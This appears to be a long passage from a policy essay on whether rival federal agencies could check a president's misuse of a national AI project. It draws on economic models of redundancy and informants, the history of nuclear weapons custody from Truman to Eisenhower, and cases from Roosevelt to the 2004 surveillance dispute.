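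Landau's and Bendor's calculations treat agencies like parts that break at random. Ting's *A Strategic Theory of Bureaucratic Redundancy* (2003) instead models agencies that make choices. A political superior decides how many agencies to give a task to, and the agencies, which may want a different policy from hers, choose what policy to pursue or how hard to work. Ting found that duplication can help her when the agencies disagree with her, but helps less if even one of them is close to her views. In that case, several agencies may accomplish less than one would. She may also not need duplicate agencies if she can take the task away from an agency, presumably because that threat disciplines it much as a rival would. A president can make this threat only over tasks he assigned by order.

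An example with invented numbers shows how several agencies might do less than one. Suppose two agencies both want a task done, and either could do it alone. Each gains 10 if the task gets done but loses 3 if it does the work itself. Each would therefore prefer that the other do it. If they can't coordinate and both follow the same strategy, each works only 70% of the time in equilibrium, because the expected loss from staying idle (a 30% chance of losing 10) then equals the 3 lost by working. Both stay idle 9% of the time, whereas a single agency would always do the task.

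Resistance to the president has the same problem. Suppose five agencies all want Congress to know about an improper order, but each would rather another agency took the blame for reporting it. With the same values of 10 and 3, each agency stays silent about 74% of the time, and all five stay silent 22% of the time. Adding agencies makes exposure less likely, which reverses the earlier result for leaks, where each official acted independently of the others and each additional informed official raised the chance of exposure.

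Rivalry among agencies could solve this problem, even though simply having more agencies can't. An agency that expects to take over the offender's mission may gain by reporting it, so it has no reason to wait for another agency to do so. This works only if an agency is at fault and the president doesn't decide who gets its mission.

### Rivals as informants

A second agency can also reveal what the first wants to hide. Acquisition Talk's *DoD's attempt at rational calculus may be the height of folly* (2021) quotes Landau's warning that nobody could detect errors in an organisation with the minimum number of parts. In the blog's example, the Pentagon was paying more than $400 million on average for a rocket launch, and learned only after SpaceX built the Falcon 9 that a launch to low Earth orbit could cost less than $100 million.

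Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, examined when competition of this sort brings out the truth. In their model, interested parties try to influence a decision-maker with evidence he can verify, so they can withhold evidence but not forge it. If he is sophisticated and knows what evidence matters and what the parties want, he may need only one of them to learn the truth.

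Suppose an Energy Department laboratory has given its own frontier model a safety score from 0 to 10 and wants the president to think the model is safe. A laboratory with a 10 would reveal it, so silence implies a 9 or less. A laboratory with a 9 would then reveal its score too, to keep the president from assuming a lower one, and the same reasoning continues down to 0. The president can therefore treat silence as the worst score. But this fails if he doesn't know the laboratory ran the test or doesn't think to ask.

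Milgrom and Roberts found that when the decision-maker is poorly informed or unsophisticated, competition does not generally bring out all the facts, but it can if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed. According to Gentzkow and Kamenica, two economists who extended this work, someone with the evidence must want the facts known, whatever they are. If the Pentagon hopes to take over the Energy Department's model, it has a reason to reveal a low score, and the Energy Department has a reason to reveal a high one.

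Someone also has to find the evidence. *Advocates* (Dewatripont and Tirole 1999) models a decision-maker who cannot see how hard his agents search and can reward them only according to what he decides. Suppose he asks one office to look for reasons both for and against deploying a model. If the office finds strong reasons on both sides, they cancel out and he keeps the existing policy, just as he would if it had found nothing. Once the office has found reasons on one side, it therefore has little incentive to look for reasons on the other, or to reveal them. If he instead assigns each side to a separate office and rewards each office when its side wins, both have a reason to search for their own side's evidence, and he can get the same information for less money.

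*Partisan Advocates* extends this result to cases where the decision-maker can pay for the information itself. Partisan agents still cost less than impartial ones, and the decision-maker prefers partisan advocacy to the alternatives. Rival agencies are already partisan in this sense, because winning a dispute may bring them a larger budget or a new mission.

In these models, rivalry benefits whoever receives the agencies' reports. Katyal compared overlapping agencies to a competitive market, which serves its clients better than a monopolist does, but the client in his comparison is the president. Rival agencies might tell the president that an AI model is unsafe, which could prevent a serious mistake. They might also tell him which general counsel is drafting an objection and which laboratory is stalling. He could then replace the likely objectors, or give an improper order directly to a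 willing agency so that nobody else has a chance to refuse it.

Competing informants check the president only if Congress, the courts or the public receive what they reveal. The same models can treat a congressional committee as the decision-maker, but their conditions are then harder to meet. Members usually know less than the president about which tests exist, so they can infer less from an agency's silence and depend more on informants with opposed interests. Agencies also have less incentive to inform Congress. An agency that exposes a rival to the president may win the rival's mission, but one that exposes the president to Congress offends the person who assigns missions. Congress can reduce this problem by requiring reports, so that no agency has to volunteer information, or by giving the informant money that the president cannot take away.

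### Divide and rule

Rivals may also fail to resist a president because each fears that he will buy off the other. *Kleptocracy and Divide-and-Rule* (Acemoglu, Robinson and Verdier, 2004) models how rulers who plunder their countries stay in power when most people would gain from removing them. It assumes that institutions are weak and that groups of citizens can depose the ruler only by cooperating. If one group proposes removing the ruler, he can tax it heavily and give the proceeds to the other group, which then does better by staying loyal. The first group foresees this and never makes the proposal.

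The ruler can then exploit both groups without paying any bribes, because the threat alone is enough. The strategy works better when he has outside money, such as foreign aid or oil revenue, and when the groups care mostly about the near future. An outsider would see neither revolt nor bribery and might conclude that the citizens were content.

Rivalry between agencies can help a president when each wants missions that the other could lose. Suppose he can carry out an order if the Pentagon or the Energy Department objects alone, but not if they object together. If the Energy Department proposes a joint objection, he can offer the Pentagon one of the Energy Department's AI missions. If the Pentagon values that mission at 4 and stopping the order at 3, it will decline to join. The Energy Department expects this, so it doesn't propose the objection, and both agencies obey without the president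 having to move the mission.

The comparison with a kleptocrat has limits. A president cannot tax agencies or, in general, move money between departments, but he can offer access, promotions and any mission he assigned by order. Career officials who expect to outlast him should also be harder to win over than appointees who will leave when he does. Most importantly, the strategy works only if the objectors need each other to block him. If carrying out the order requires both agencies, either can stop it alone, and the president has to win over both. In a practice called counterbalancing, rulers keep rival armed forces so that none can act against them alone. They too rely on rivals finding it hard to cooperate.

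### What the models leave out

The five-agency calculation assumes that each official knows what she is being asked to do. In a secret project, the president's staff could divide an improper order into tasks that each look routine. One agency might supply computing power and another data, and neither would be told what the model was for. If only one official in four could recognise the purpose of her task, each official's chance of refusing would fall from 0.3 to 0.075, and an order that needed all five agencies would succeed with probability 0.68 instead of 0.17. Secrecy would also make competing informants less useful to Congress, which can draw conclusions from an agency's silence about a test only if it knows the agency had something to test.

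Officials may also disagree about whether an order is improper. The example assumes that the order is improper and gives officials a fixed chance of refusing it, but a real order might rest on a vague statute and a confident legal opinion. Some officials would think it lawful, and others would have doubts but not enough to risk their careers. With frontier models, they might dispute facts as well as law. For example, the legality of the president's use of a surveillance system could depend on how often it collects Americans' messages by mistake, and the agencies might have no agreed way to measure that.

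Finally, rivals can collude. Agencies might jointly refuse an order, which would help them against a president who could otherwise choose among them. They might also agree to withhold information. Milgrom and Roberts's result for a poorly informed decision-maker depends on the parties having opposed interests, and agencies that compete over one matter may agree on another. The Pentagon and the Energy Department could fight over every new supercomputer and still both hide a failed safety test if they expected Congress to cut the whole project's budget in response.

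## The nuclear precedent: agencies fought over the bomb while the president kept the decision

The United States has already run a secret national project to develop a powerful new technology, nuclear weapons. During and after the Second World War, the Army, the Navy, the Air Force, a civilian commission and two laboratories competed for parts of the programme. Enough records are now open to show who held the weapons in most years and who could order their use.

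### The Army's project

In 1942, Franklin Roosevelt gave the Army responsibility for building the atomic bomb. The Army put General Leslie Groves in charge of what became the Manhattan Project. The project had uranium plants at Oak Ridge in Tennessee, plutonium reactors at Hanford in Washington state and a design laboratory at Los Alamos in New Mexico. Companies and universities ran most of the work under contract, but they answered to Groves. Roosevelt also told the Army to keep the Navy out of its deliberations, according to OSTI's *The Navy and Thermal Diffusion*, part of an Energy Department history.

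The Navy ran its own uranium research because it wanted nuclear-powered submarines. In 1941 it gave the physicist Philip Abelson $100,000 to study thermal diffusion, according to the Nuclear Museum. This method puts a liquid uranium compound between a hot pipe and a cold one, and the lighter uranium atoms needed for a bomb gradually collect near the hot surface. The Navy's scientists worked in isolation from the Army's project and competed with it, according to the Naval Submarine League.

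By spring 1944 both of the Army's main methods of enriching uranium were in trouble. Abelson's results reached Los Alamos through William Parsons, a naval officer who worked there. In the Nuclear Museum's *The S-50 Plant*, Abelson recalls being told to bring a summary of his work to a theatre balcony at eight in the evening, where Parsons met him. Robert Oppenheimer, the laboratory's director, wrote to Groves about thermal diffusion in late April, and Groves had a full-scale plant built at Oak Ridge in 69 days.

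Rivalry may not be the only reason the Army had neglected the method. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* notes that a government committee had decided in 1940 that the method was not worth pursuing. Either way, the Navy's work helped the project by giving Groves a fallback, much as Landau's theory of duplication would predict, and it did not limit what the president could do with the bomb.

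Historians disagree about how large a part Harry Truman, who became president in April 1945, played in the decision to use the first atomic bombs. The Army historian Morton (1990), in *The Decision To Use the Atomic Bomb*, writes that there was never any doubt that Truman made the decision. The President and the Bomb's *Presidential unilateral nuclear use authority under Truman*, a history of who may order a nuclear attack, calls his role peripheral. Groves wrote the order to bomb Japan, and the secretary of war, Henry Stimson, approved it on 25 July. Truman agreed informally to plans already under way, and Groves later called Truman's decision "one of noninterference." Truman may not have understood that two bombs would fall within days of each other.

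The two accounts conflict less than they appear to. Truman had the authority to stop the bombing, as Morton says, but he relied heavily on the people running the project for information about it. A rival agency with its own information might have told him more. But he did not need a rival agency to take control, even while the Army held every weapon and laboratory. On 10 August, the day after the bombing of Nagasaki, Groves reported that another bomb could be ready in about a week. General George Marshall, the Army's chief of staff, replied that no one was to release it over Japan "without express authority from the President."

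Britain held the only formal veto over the use of the bomb. Under the Quebec Agreement of 1943, the United States needed British consent to use the weapon against another country. The two governments cancelled the agreement in 1948.

### Truman refuses the military's request

After the war, Congress rejected a bill that would have let serving officers help run the nuclear programme. Instead, it passed the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which put the five civilians of the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) in charge. A liaison committee represented the armed forces, and a joint committee of Congress oversaw the programme. The AEC took over the existing weapons in the last weeks of 1946, according to *History of the Custody and Deployment of Nuclear Weapons* (1978), a once-secret study by the Office of the Assistant to the Secretary of Defense (Atomic Energy).

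The Act gave the commissioners the same protection from dismissal as members of the Federal Trade Commission. They could refuse the armed forces' requests for weapons, but the Act let the president order the AEC to hand weapons over whenever he thought national defence required it.

There were few bombs to hand over at first. When the AEC's chairman, David Lilienthal, briefed Truman in April 1947, there were about 13, none of them assembled. The written report left the number blank, and Lilienthal told it to Truman aloud.

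The armed forces soon asked for custody of the bombs. They argued that the people who would use the weapons in a war needed to know how to handle them, and that dividing control between two organisations could cause confusion in an emergency. Norris Bradbury, who had succeeded Oppenheimer at Los Alamos, replied that the weapons were too complicated for the military to maintain. The request became more urgent in June 1948, when the Soviet Union blockaded Berlin. Truman sent bombers to Europe but kept the bombs in the United States.

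Both sides put their case to Truman on 21 July 1948, in a meeting that lasted about fifteen minutes. James Forrestal, the first secretary of defence, summarised it in a note, *Meeting at the White House* (1948), now in the National Security Archive. Forrestal had asked for an executive order giving the military custody of the bomb. Lilienthal objected that the bomb was not simply another weapon, because using it would have far-reaching diplomatic consequences. Truman said he was responsible for any decision to use it and intended to keep that responsibility.

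In his own notes, the National Security Archive's *Meeting with the President* (1948), Lilienthal wrote that he told Truman that for the AEC to lecture him on such broad questions would be like teaching his grandmother to spin, and Truman chuckled. The secretary of the army, Kenneth Royall, then complained that 98% of the money for atomic energy was going into weapons, which made no sense "if we aren't going to use them". Lilienthal thought this could hardly have reassured a president who was wondering whether to trust the military with the bomb. He may have exaggerated how badly his opponents did, but Forrestal's note agrees with him about what Truman said.

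Truman turned the request down within days. In a letter to Forrestal, he cited public policy, the close link between custody and weapons research, the efficiency of the existing system and the state of the world. A week before the meeting, he had told Forrestal privately and more bluntly that he did not want to "have some dashing lieutenant colonel decide" when to drop a bomb. He also seems to have preferred the AEC because it shared his views. According to a book extract in CrimeReads, Lilienthal once assured him that the commissioners had no wish to use the weapons, and Truman answered that this was why he believed in a civilian commission.

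Rivalry among the armed services probably hurt their case. In May 1948 the budget director, James Webb, watched Truman give each of the service chiefs a written reprimand for not following instructions. Webb told Lilienthal afterwards that giving the bombs to "these competing, jealous, insubordinate Services" was a terrible prospect. Truman did not give this as a reason, but Webb's remark shows how rivalry between agencies can lead a president's advisers to oppose giving control to any of them.

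In *Guarding the guardians*, the political scientist Peter Feaver treats custody policy in these years as "assertive" control, in which civilians limit what officers can do by themselves even if this leaves the armed forces less ready for war. The arrangement limited Truman very little, because he could end it with a directive. A nuclear attack required both the agency that held the bombs and the one that flew the bombers, but both had to follow his orders.

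### NSC-30

Settling who controlled the weapons left open who could decide to use them. In May 1948, Royall asked the National Security Council whether the president, the Joint Chiefs of Staff acting on their own initiative, or someone else should make that decision. A State Department official found it hard to see how anyone except the president, the council and the Joint Chiefs could have that authority. *NSC-30, “United States Policy on Atomic Warfare”*, from The President and the Bomb, takes this as a sign that sole presidential control was far from obvious at the time.

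In September, NSC-30, the National Security Council's *United States Policy on Atomic Warfare*, left the decision to use atomic weapons to the president, to be made "when he considers such decision to be required." It told the military to plan for using the weapons but advised against deciding in advance whether or when to use them. NSC-30 argued that no one could foresee how a war would begin, and that debating the question might lead the Soviet Union to think the United States would hold back. The generals therefore had to plan atomic attacks without knowing whether the president would allow them.

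NSC-30 gave no department a right to be consulted, let alone a veto, but it was only a policy. In November 1950, during the Korean War, Truman's press office stated that "by law" only the president could authorise the use of the bomb, but *The President and the Bomb* points out that no statute gave him that exclusive power. His sole authority rested on his own directives and on the military not having the bombs in its possession.

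### Custody passes to the military

The second of these supports disappeared during the 1950s. Early atomic bombs had a removable nuclear core, so Truman could give way to the armed forces gradually. In June 1950 he let them have 90 bombs without cores for training. After war broke out in Korea, he let them keep more of these at bases in Britain, on Guam and aboard aircraft carriers, while the AEC kept the cores in the United States.

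The military received its first complete bombs in April 1951. The AEC had owned the weapons for more than four years, but its chairman, Lilienthal's successor Gordon Dean, learned almost by accident that the Joint Chiefs had asked Truman for a small number of them. Dean telephoned the White House. Truman had already decided to approve the request by the time he saw Dean on 6 April. He assigned nine bombs to General Hoyt Vandenberg, the Air Force chief of staff, as his personal representative, and they went to Guam.

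By this time the AEC's custody was largely a formality. The Pentagon's history says the AEC had 11 staff at one storage site and the military had about 500. One commissioner called AEC custody "an empty concept". In the spring of 1951 the commissioners joined the military's liaison committee in proposing to give the armed forces more cores, but the Joint Chiefs rejected the offer as "untimely".

In September 1952 Truman agreed in principle that the military should hold the weapons kept overseas, and as many in the United States as it needed to be ready for war. But he transferred no more complete bombs before he left office. Dwight Eisenhower, who succeeded him in January 1953, went much further. That June he allowed the military to take cores to Guam and the carriers. From 1955 the AEC kept control of weapons at military bases that exceeded 600 kilotons, roughly forty times the explosive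 force of the Hiroshima bomb. The Joint Chiefs complained that AEC custodians slowed everything down, and from 1957 military officers guarded these weapons on the AEC's behalf. In February 1959 Eisenhower gave the military these weapons too, leaving the AEC with a reserve.

| End of financial year | Complete weapons held by the AEC | Held by the armed forces |
|---|---|---|
| 1947 | 13 | 0 |
| 1951 | 429 | 9 |
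| 1953 | 1,152 | 9 |
| 1955 | 1,499 | 781 |
| 1957 | 3,578 | 2,250 |
| 1959 | 3,968 | 8,337 |

These totals match those in the Pentagon's history. Censors removed the military's share from the released copy, but a second declassified study supplies it.

The military had won the custody dispute, but not the right to decide on a nuclear war. The President and the Bomb attributes the transfers to sealed weapons, whose cores could no longer be stored separately, and to fear of a surprise attack that would leave no time to fetch the bombs. In 1956 Eisenhower did give commanders advance authority to use nuclear weapons in the air defence of the United States, a practice historians call predelegation. A commander could then have fired without asking him, but only because Eisenhower had allowed it, and he or a later president could revoke that permission.

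Competition among the services had more effect on the size of the stockpile. At congressional hearings in 1956 and 1957, General James Gavin said the Army needed 151,000 nuclear weapons, at a time when the whole country had fewer than 6,000. The heads of the Navy and the Air Force said they were satisfied with the planned numbers, and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs saw no need for a major expansion of production. Because the services disagreed, the committee heard conflicting evidence that it might not have heard from a single service.

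The same committee also questioned the president's authority, which the agencies rarely did. In February 1960 its acting chairman, Chet Holifield, asked whether a president could let an allied fighter take off with an American nuclear weapon before any attack had begun. Eisenhower's officials argued that he could, if the pilots followed strict rules. The Pentagon had not yet put the arrangement into practice.

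### A second weapons laboratory

In January 1950 Truman ordered the AEC to develop a hydrogen bomb, which would be far more powerful than the weapons used on Japan. The AEC's General Advisory Committee, a group of scientists chaired by Oppenheimer, had advised against it. In October 1951 its members recommended testing a device but still opposed further research, according to Physics and History's *The Second Weapons Lab* (2020). Many people in the Pentagon thought the AEC was stalling.

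Edward Teller, a physicist who wanted faster progress, pressed for a second laboratory to compete with Los Alamos. The advisers opposed the idea, and Teller failed to persuade the commissioners. He then took his campaign to the Pentagon and the joint committee of Congress. By late March 1952 he had so many allies that the AEC gave in. The new laboratory opened at Livermore, California, on 2 September (Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, 2022).

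*Creating the Nuclear Weapons Laboratory at Livermore* (Hacker, 1993) gives reasons to doubt that this was a case of an agency stalling a president until others built a substitute for it. Barton Hacker was the laboratory's historian, yet he calls the familiar story of Teller against Oppenheimer partisan and incomplete. He gives more credit to the physicist Ernest Lawrence, who had obtained a disused naval air station at Livermore for a giant accelerator meant to make nuclear materials. New discoveries of uranium in Colorado weakened the case for the accelerator, but the site remained. Meanwhile, Lawrence's colleague Herbert York had led a group of young physicists through a successful experiment at a nuclear test in 1951. Oppenheimer and Dean both later testified that having such people available had helped change their minds about a second laboratory.

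Truman also did not need a substitute for Los Alamos. The laboratory, supposedly too slow, produced the device for the first full test of a hydrogen bomb on 1 November 1952, two months after its rival at Livermore opened. The pressure for a second laboratory had come mainly from scientists, the Air Force and Congress, so Truman got one without having to ask for it.

Competition changed how the United States designed its nuclear weapons. *Laid-Back in the Lab, Maybe, but They Spurred the Weapons Race* (Markoff, 2011) cites the researcher Sybil Francis, who describes Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory as a competitor intended to create new ideas. The laboratory acknowledges that its first nuclear tests failed, but it went on to design the warhead for the Polaris submarine missile. As a second weapons laboratory, it also had its own budget to defend in Washington and its own supporters.

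Each laboratory also had scientists who could find faults in the other's designs. This peer review became more important after the United States stopped testing nuclear weapons in 1992, since nobody could settle a dispute with a test explosion. The laboratories' directors now report every year on whether the weapons are safe and reliable, and the law requires the president to forward their reports to Congress. Congress therefore has a source of information outside the White House, but it owes this to the statute as much as to the rivalry. Neither laboratory has ever had authority over the weapons' use, so once a warhead had gone to the armed forces, a president could order an attack without the consent of the scientists who designed it.

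### How far the comparison with AI holds

People who propose a centralised AI project often invoke the Manhattan Project, but an AI model, unlike an atomic bomb, can be copied, which affects who can control it. While the AEC had the bombs' cores, the Air Force could not use them, and handing them over left the AEC with fewer. If the Energy Department gave the Pentagon a copy of a model, both would have it, and guarding the original would not stop the Pentagon from using its copy. Copying could therefore turn complementary agencies into substitutes in a day, whereas the transfer of the nuclear stockpile took most of a decade. This would help a president who wanted to find a willing agency but hurt one who, like Truman, wanted to keep a weapon away from officers he did not trust.

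The hardware is closer to the nuclear case. Running a frontier model for many users takes large numbers of specialised chips, which fill buildings and use a great deal of electricity. An agency with a copy of a model but too few chips to run it at that scale would still depend on whoever had the other chips.

The government also owned the bombs. It had paid for them, the 1946 Act made it the sole owner of the material inside them, and Truman could move them by directive. Today's frontier models belong to private companies, which have shareholders and other customers. A company that refused to supply a model would be acting from outside the executive branch, so its position would resemble Britain's under the Quebec Agreement more than the AEC's. The Pentagon's choice of eight suppliers and the contract terms in the White House directive already weaken the companies' power to refuse. If the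 government nationalised the companies or built its own models, even this outside check would disappear, and the nuclear comparison would be much closer.

Physical custody matters less for AI because people can use a model without possessing it. An agency can send requests to a data centre that another agency or a company runs, and the host can record the requests or cut the agency off. Truman had a crude version of this power to cut off access while the AEC kept the cores, and later presidents regained some of it with coded locks on the weapons. Remote access would give the president tight control over a national AI project if the host answered to him. If Congress or a court could obtain the host's records, investigators could also learn who had used the model and for what.

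Perhaps the largest difference between nuclear weapons and AI is how often someone has to decide. NSC-30 reserved one rare decision for the president. Agencies using AI might make thousands of smaller decisions every day, such as whose messages to search or which target to examine next, and no president could approve each one. He would have to set general rules in advance, as Eisenhower did for air defence, and officials would apply them. If those officials recognised improper tasks, they would have many more chances to refuse or to report abuse than the few people who pass on an order for a nuclear attack.

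Truman and Lilienthal worried that generals might use the bomb without the president's approval, and they built a system to prevent that. With AI, many people also worry that the president might misuse it. Nuclear weapons are poorly suited to watching or silencing political opponents at home, but an AI system could do both. The nuclear record is strong evidence that a president can keep sole control of a decision while agencies fight over everything related to it. It is much weaker evidence about whether agencies would obey an improper order, because no president since 1945 has ordered a nuclear attack and no agency has had to decide whether to carry one out.

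## American cases from Roosevelt to Bush: resisted, bypassed or played off

Outside the nuclear programme, officials have often faced presidential orders they thought unwise or illegal. Four cases between 1935 and 2004 are unusually well documented, because historians or official investigators later obtained the files and questioned the people involved. In each, the outcome depended heavily on what the objectors could withhold and whether the president could manage without it.

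### Roosevelt gives two men the same job

Franklin Roosevelt often gave overlapping jobs to people who disliked each other. In *The Coming of the New Deal* (1958), the historian Arthur Schlesinger Jr. wrote that Roosevelt's favourite technique was to "keep grants of authority incomplete, jurisdictions uncertain, charters overlapping."

In April 1935 Congress gave Roosevelt nearly $5 billion for relief and public works, and a lot of freedom to decide who would spend it. Harold Ickes, the secretary of the interior, already ran an agency that built dams and bridges carefully and slowly. Harry Hopkins, who ran federal relief, wanted to put millions of people to work at once. Roosevelt's order of May 1935 made Ickes chairman of the committee that recommended how to divide the money. It also gave Hopkins a new agency, the Works Progress Administration, with permission to run "small useful projects"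 of its own.

Hopkins soon had many small projects, and Ickes fought him for months. Ickes could withhold his committee's recommendation and his own agency's engineers, but Roosevelt needed neither, because Hopkins could hire people without them. Both men took their complaints to Roosevelt, who settled the disputes himself. By early 1936 Hopkins employed about three million people. Ickes tried to resign that May, but Roosevelt refused to let him go.

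Richard Neustadt, a political scientist who had worked in Truman's White House, used Roosevelt as his model in *Presidential Power* (1960). He thought the competition brought Roosevelt information, as well as decisions while he still had a real choice. One former aide told Neustadt about spending days digging up a story for Roosevelt, only to find that Roosevelt already knew it, along with something the aide had missed. Schlesinger conceded that the method caused confusion and exasperation lower down. It also took up a great deal of Roosevelt's time, but it left the final decision with him.

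Ickes did defeat Roosevelt three years later. Under the Helium Act of 1937, the government could export helium only if the secretary of the interior and every member of a munitions board agreed. After Germany annexed Austria in 1938, Ickes refused to approve a sale to the German Zeppelin company. Roosevelt was willing to sell, but his solicitor general, Robert Jackson, advised him that he could not overrule Ickes. Roosevelt could have dismissed Ickes but didn't, and the Germans flew their new airship on hydrogen. Ickes had been just as stubborn in 1935, but this time the law required his approval.

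### The Huston Plan

In June 1970 Richard Nixon asked the heads of the FBI, the CIA, the NSA and the Defense Intelligence Agency how to collect more intelligence on anti-war and black radical groups. The agencies drew up a list of options, and a White House aide, Tom Charles Huston, recommended most of the strongest ones. He told his superiors in writing that opening mail was illegal and that break-ins amounted to burglary. On 14 July Nixon's chief of staff, H. R. Haldeman, replied that Nixon had approved. On 23 July Huston sent the agencies an order lifting restrictions on opening mail, breaking into homes and offices, electronic surveillance and recruiting student informants. The Church Committee, a Senate inquiry that interviewed nearly everyone involved, published these findings in its *Supplementary Detailed Staff Reports on Intelligence Activities and the Rights of Americans* (1976).

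J. Edgar Hoover, the FBI's director, had signed the list of options but added footnotes objecting to most of them. He was in a strong position to resist because the CIA and the NSA relied on the results of FBI break-ins and wiretaps. His agents had carried these out for years before he cut them back in the mid-1960s, and both agencies wanted him to start again. He could also leak the plan, and Huston recalled the attorney general, John Mitchell, warning that this would leave the president in an untenable position (Prados and Nichter, *Spying on Americans*, 2020).

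Hoover went to Attorney General Mitchell, who had never heard of the plan, and then, rather than refuse, wrote to him that the FBI would carry it out if Mitchell directed it to. He added that the FBI would continue to ask Mitchell to authorise sensitive techniques case by case, which would have put Mitchell's name on each burglary. Nixon himself had signed nothing, because Haldeman had passed on his approval and Huston had signed the order. At the DIA, the director and his assistant joked that Nixon and Haldeman "didn't have the guts" to sign it.

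On 27 July Mitchell told Nixon that the risk of disclosure outweighed the likely benefit, and the White House recalled the order. By the end of the next day each agency had returned its copy, but marks on the paper showed that the agencies had first removed the staples and photocopied the order. Huston spent the next weeks trying to reverse the decision. He wrote to Haldeman, "At some point, Hoover has to be told who is President," but Haldeman took no action.

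The armed forces had resisted more quietly. Nixon had asked for an option to use them to collect intelligence at home. The Army was preparing for Senate hearings on its past surveillance of civilians, and its representative said the Army would stay out. The drafting committee included the option, but Huston thought its case for it was too weak to convince anyone, and he recommended no change. The Army's representative later said the Army would have resisted far less if the Senate had not been investigating, which supports Metzger's argument that internal checks depend on Congress.

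A year later, much of what Nixon had tried to authorise was happening anyway. The CIA kept opening mail, as it had since 1953, although the agencies had told Nixon in their report that such work had stopped. The FBI lowered the minimum age of its campus informants from 21 to 18 and opened about 10,500 new cases on student and black student groups. The NSA's list of Americans whose international messages it sought kept growing until 1973. In April 1971, under pressure from the CIA and the NSA, Mitchell reversed a freeze on FBI wiretaps, as Prados and Nichter describe.

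The agencies were therefore partly beyond Nixon's control, but this did little to help the people they were spying on. Rivalry had also kept him ignorant. Huston testified that agencies hid programmes from each other because they were working on each other's territory, and the president's aides, who sat in the same meetings, learned no more than the rivals did. Competition among the agencies did not bring out the truth here, because each had something to hide.

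### Nixon looks for someone more willing

In June 1971 newspapers began publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. Nixon wanted to find the people he suspected of planning more leaks and destroy them by leaking information about them. In a tape from 1 July, transcribed in the Miller Center's *I Really Need a Son of a Bitch* (2023), he complained that the FBI "won't get into this sort of thing". He thought the secretary of defence, Melvin Laird, had a bigger spying apparatus than the FBI, but was not sure Laird's people would do it either. He then said he needed somebody like Huston, and that he would direct that person himself.

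Nixon soon had a Special Investigations Unit in the White House, known as the Plumbers because it worked on leaks. The Plumbers burgled the office of a psychiatrist who had treated Daniel Ellsberg, the source of the Pentagon Papers, and the CIA helped them prepare. The unit closed after a few months, according to the Miller Center's *You need a team*. But two of its members, a former FBI agent and a former CIA officer, went on to work for Nixon's re-election campaign and took part in the Watergate break-in. Nixon then had a strong reason to obstruct the FBI's investigation, because it might also have uncovered the earlier crimes. He resigned in August 1974, soon after a House committee approved an article of impeachment that drew on the Huston Plan.

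In December 1970 the White House set up an interagency committee, which only wrote reports, mostly poor ones. Hoover at first refused to lend it any staff. The Church Committee found no connection between this group and the Plumbers, though some accounts treat it as their forerunner.

Nixon could replace the FBI for burglaries because they take only a few people and some tools. A president would find it much harder to replace an agency that ran a large share of a national AI project's computers. But a small White House group with access to a capable model might be able to do some work that once needed an agency.

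### Iran-Contra

Ronald Reagan's NSC staff went around two cabinet departments on a much larger scale. Reagan appointed a commission under former senator John Tower to investigate, the House and Senate held a joint investigation, and an independent counsel, Lawrence Walsh, led a criminal investigation.

On 17 January 1986 Reagan signed a secret order approving arms sales to Iran. He hoped Iran would help free American hostages in Lebanon, and he told the CIA not to inform Congress. The secretary of state, George Shultz, and the secretary of defence, Caspar Weinberger, were rivals who agreed on little, but both had told him they opposed the sales. Shultz could withhold diplomats and embassies, but the NSC staff instead used a Marine officer on the staff, Oliver North, along with a former national security adviser and private arms dealers.

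Weinberger was harder to bypass because the Pentagon owned the missiles. Israel had supplied the first ones from its own stock in 1985, but it expected the United States to replace them. When Weinberger learned that Reagan had made up his mind, he had the Army transfer missiles to the CIA, which passed them on. The Tower Commission criticised him and Shultz for distancing themselves from the operation and protecting their own records. Weinberger controlled a resource the president needed and released it anyway, so it would be a mistake to infer too much from an organisation chart.

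North was also helping the contras, rebels who were fighting Nicaragua's government. In 1984 Congress had barred the CIA, the Pentagon and any other agency involved in intelligence from spending money to support them. Reagan wanted the contras to survive, and some of his officials argued that the ban did not apply to the NSC staff. The staff found money for them outside the federal budget. It encouraged Saudi Arabia to give about $32 million and worked with private donors, and North then diverted nearly $4 million of the profits from the Iranian sales.

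A Lebanese magazine, not Shultz or Weinberger, revealed the arms sales in November 1986. By January 1987, a year after Reagan's order, the operation had collapsed, John Poindexter had resigned as national security adviser, and Walsh had begun his investigation. Three hostages had come home, but kidnappers in Lebanon had taken three more. Poindexter testified that he had deliberately not told Reagan about the diversion. If this is true, Reagan did not fully control the staff who helped him get around his departments' objections.

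In 1990 Harold Koh, a law professor, proposed that several agencies review any legal opinion authorising covert action, and that the intelligence committees in Congress see some of those opinions. Katyal later built on these proposals. In 1991 Congress required presidents to approve covert actions in writing and banned retroactive approval. Reagan had signed a retroactive approval in December 1985, and Poindexter later destroyed it.

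### The surveillance dispute of 2004

After the September 2001 attacks, George W. Bush secretly authorised the NSA to intercept some Americans' international communications without warrants. It also collected bulk telephone and internet records showing who had contacted whom but not what they said. Bush renewed the programme roughly every 45 days, and each time the attorney general, John Ashcroft, certified its legality.

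Two Justice Department lawyers came to doubt that the programme was legal. Patrick Philbin raised his concerns with Ashcroft from August 2003, and Goldsmith, by then running OLC, soon joined him. They took their doubts to the White House in December. The inspectors general of the agencies involved note in their *Unclassified Report On The President's Surveillance Program* that the two lawyers meanwhile advised Ashcroft to keep certifying the programme until they had finished a new legal analysis.

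By March 2004 Ashcroft was in hospital and his deputy, James Comey, was acting in his place. Comey refused to certify the next renewal. On the evening of 10 March Bush's counsel, Alberto Gonzales, and his chief of staff, Andrew Card, went to Ashcroft's hospital room to ask for his signature, but he also refused. The next day Bush renewed the programme without the Justice Department's certification. Gonzales signed in the attorney general's place, and the NSA kept collecting data.

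No statute made Bush's authorisation depend on that signature, so the refusal did not stop him. But the officials could still resign. Comey and the FBI's director, Robert Mueller, threatened to, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Bush-era surveillance went beyond wiretaps*, and several others were close to doing the same. Bush would have had to explain, in an election year, why the leaders of his Justice Department had left together. The History News Network's *George W. Bush Made Retroactive N.S.A. ‘Fix’ After Hospital Room Showdown* recounts that he tried to fix the problem by authorising parts of the programme retroactively, but this did not satisfy the officials. He met Comey and Mueller on 12 March and agreed to make changes.

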